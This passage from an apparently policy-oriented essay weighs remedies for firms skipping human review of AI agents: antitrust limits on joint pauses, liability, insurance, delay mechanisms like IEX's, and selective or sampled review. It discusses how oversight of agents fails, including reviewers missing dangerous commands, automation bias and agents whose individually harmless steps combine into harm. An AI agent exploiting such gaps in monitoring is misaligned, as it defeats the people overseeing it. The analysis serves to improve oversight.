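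European regulators have punished an agreement to hold back technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the others. That agreement made cars dirtier, and a pause for safety would have a much better purpose. EU law can exempt agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm to competition. But companies would have to show that customers got a fair share of those benefits, which is difficult when the benefit is preventing a catastrophe.

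Rivals have several options that carry less antitrust risk. Each can pause by itself, as several developers did in 2026. They can lobby together for a law, and American courts have protected joint lobbying since 1961. They can also usually share safety methods. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and give them a defence against antitrust claims. The legal risk rises sharply once competitors discuss release dates or how much to produce. Firms that deploy agents face the same risk. If all the airlines in a market agreed that a person must approve every fare cut their agents proposed, a regulator would probably treat the agreement as price fixing.

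A government order avoids most of these difficulties, but it gives established companies a reason to influence its terms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A limit that holds every company to the same pace also tends to preserve their current ranking.

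Compliance costs can protect incumbents too. A $2 million annual audit takes 0.002% of revenue at a company with $100 billion in sales, but 20% at a start-up with $10 million. Amodei's proposal would limit this effect by exempting companies well behind the frontier, and the EU has simplified some requirements for smaller firms. Neither measure settles who should decide, which is the question Karpf raises. The AI Futures Project's computing quotas are less open to abuse because they are the same for every frontier company, whereas officials who dislike a company could pressure an assessor to exaggerate its risk.

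### Making the firm pay for the harm

Liability reduces the advantage a rival gains by skipping checks, without requiring it to run its business in a particular way. In the earlier break-even calculation, a $15 check prevented an average of $160 of damage, but the firm would have borne only $8 of that. If outsiders could recover even 5% of the other $152 from the firm, the check would save the firm more than it cost.

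When reviewers catch fewer errors, outsiders must recover more of their losses in court before a firm gains by checking. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of errors, as the paid testers did with dangerous commands, the same check prevents about $27 of damage, and outsiders would have to recover about 53% of their losses. That would be hard, because many victims never sue and some never learn that an AI agent harmed them.

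American negligence law uses a version of the same calculation. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. If the burden is smaller, a firm that omits the precaution is negligent. Hand's formula includes everybody's losses, so a firm would be negligent for skipping the $15 check even though skipping it was profitable. Hand also ruled in 1932 that tugboat owners could be at fault for sailing without radios when hardly any of their competitors carried them, so a firm can't necessarily excuse itself by showing that its rivals had stopped reviewing too.

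Lawmakers and courts have begun to apply such principles to AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed applicants over forty to bring a collective action against Workday, whose software screens job applications. The court had already held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software, so a tool's maker may have to pay as well as the firm that deploys it.

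The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, but a revised directive on defective products, which expressly includes software, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The revised directive covers people who suffer injury or property damage, so it would not help a business that lost money because a supplier's agent cancelled its order.

Developers disagree less about liability than one might expect. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that AI law should not weaken existing liability, and that a company should not escape it merely by complying with regulations. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. The main difficulty is that a loss can exceed what the firm is worth, and a bankrupt company pays its victims very little.

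Compulsory insurance could deal with part of that problem. The firm in the earlier example is worth $5 million and produces 10,000 outputs a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $50 million loss. Ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit, full cover would cost $500,000 a year without human review, or $100,000 if reviewers caught 80% of the disasters. The firm would spend $150,000 on checks to save $400,000 in premiums. Without a legal requirement, it would probably not buy that much cover, since its owners can't lose more than $5 million.

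The insurer also has to know whether the reviewers are any good. Many insurers don't yet want to take the risk. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An exclusion leaves the loss with the firm, which gives the firm a reason to be careful if it has enough money to lose, but its victims go uncompensated if it can't pay.

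In 2025, specialist insurers began to cover AI failures. Armilla started selling cover for AI products with backing from insurers at Lloyd's of London, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company started combining insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard. Careful firms could eventually get lower premiums through these audits, but insurers have few past claims from which to calculate a fair price.

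### A market that ignores small delays

The stock exchange IEX reduced the reward for speed by slowing everyone down. Its founders objected that the fastest traders could see a price change on one exchange and trade at the old price on another. IEX therefore sends incoming orders through about 38 miles of coiled optical fibre, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second.

The delay works because it doesn't apply to the price data IEX itself receives. Suppose an investor has asked IEX to buy a share at the midpoint of the best prices across all markets, and that midpoint falls from $10.00 to $9.99. A fast trader sees the change and sends an order to sell to the investor at $10.00. While that order is in the coil, IEX receives the new prices and lowers the investor's bid to $9.99, so the trader gains nothing from seeing the change first.

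IEX opened as a private trading venue in 2013, and the SEC approved it as a full exchange in 2016. For most of the years since, it has handled roughly 2 to 3% of American share trading. A competitor, NYSE American, copied the delay in 2017 and dropped it in 2019. IEX's small share doesn't prove that investors disliked the delay, because other exchanges paid brokers rebates for certain orders, which gave brokers a reason to send them elsewhere. But it does suggest that a fairer design can hold a niche even if no rule makes other markets adopt it.

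IEX's delay is far too short for human review. A two-hour check takes about 20 million times as long. The SEC accepted the delay because it was less than a thousandth of a second, short enough for IEX's prices to still count as immediately available. The New York Stock Exchange's human floor had lost the protection given to such prices because it took several seconds.

The principle still works on a longer timescale where buyers don't need an instant answer. If a city opens all the bids for a contract at noon on Friday, a firm whose agent drafts a bid on Tuesday can spend two days checking it and lose nothing to a rival that submits in ten minutes. An online marketplace could collect agents' offers for a scarce batch of stock until the end of the day and then sell it to the highest bidder. But sellers who want their money at once may prefer a competing marketplace that doesn't wait.

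### Checking less, and checking better

Better checking is the only one of these remedies that a firm can adopt by itself. It can start by having people review only actions that are expensive or hard to undo. Suppose an agent does ten tasks a day and reviewing each takes two hours, or $120 of a reviewer's pay. One task is a bank transfer, where an average error costs $50,000, and the other nine are internal notes, where an average error costs $200. If 2% of tasks go wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, reviewing everything costs $1,200 a day and prevents about $829 of losses, while reviewing only the transfer costs $120 and prevents $800.

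The nine notes also go out without delay, so the firm competes at nearly full speed. It also helps to make more actions reversible. If an agent's emails are held for ten minutes before sending, or if it works on a copy of a database, people have a chance to correct it without approving each step.

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows that selective checking can work when the stakes are high. Normally two radiologists read each scan. In the trial's new procedure, software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, and only the riskiest scans went to two radiologists. The rest went to one. Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2023 on the first 80,000 women, about half of whom had the new procedure. It cut the number of readings by 44%, and radiologists found 244 cancers, compared with 203 in the other group. However, a person still read every scan, and a scan doesn't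 change while a radiologist looks at it. An AI agent can take several steps that look harmless separately but do harm together, and a system that sorts actions one by one may miss this.

For the low-risk work, a firm can read a random sample afterwards. If 2% of 10,000 outputs are wrong and careful reviewers read 500, they will find about ten errors and leave about 190 in circulation. Sampling is more useful as a warning that the error rate has risen. If a model update raises it to 6%, the reviewers will find about 30 errors, and the firm can stop the agent. Sampling is nearly useless against very rare disasters. At 500 outputs a year, a reviewer would need an average of 2,000 years to find a one-in-a-million failure.

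Software can also help people with the checks that remain. Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than its paid testers did, but people working with software can raise fewer false alarms than software alone. In 2024 OpenAI researchers led by Nat McAleese trained a model to criticise code. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone but reported fewer problems that didn't exist, so a firm would spend less time investigating them.

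Reviewers may copy the software's mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. A firm can reduce the problem by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's, though the software then saves them less time.

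Selective, assisted review can become a formality as easily as reading everything can, because the remaining reviewers mostly see good work that a machine has already approved. Planting known errors would show whether they are still paying attention. An insurer or a regulator could then ask a firm what share of those errors its reviewers catch, instead of asking for its review policy, and set premiums or penalties accordingly. The planted errors would have to be as subtle as the ones the firm's agents make, and the firm would be tempted to plant easy ones.
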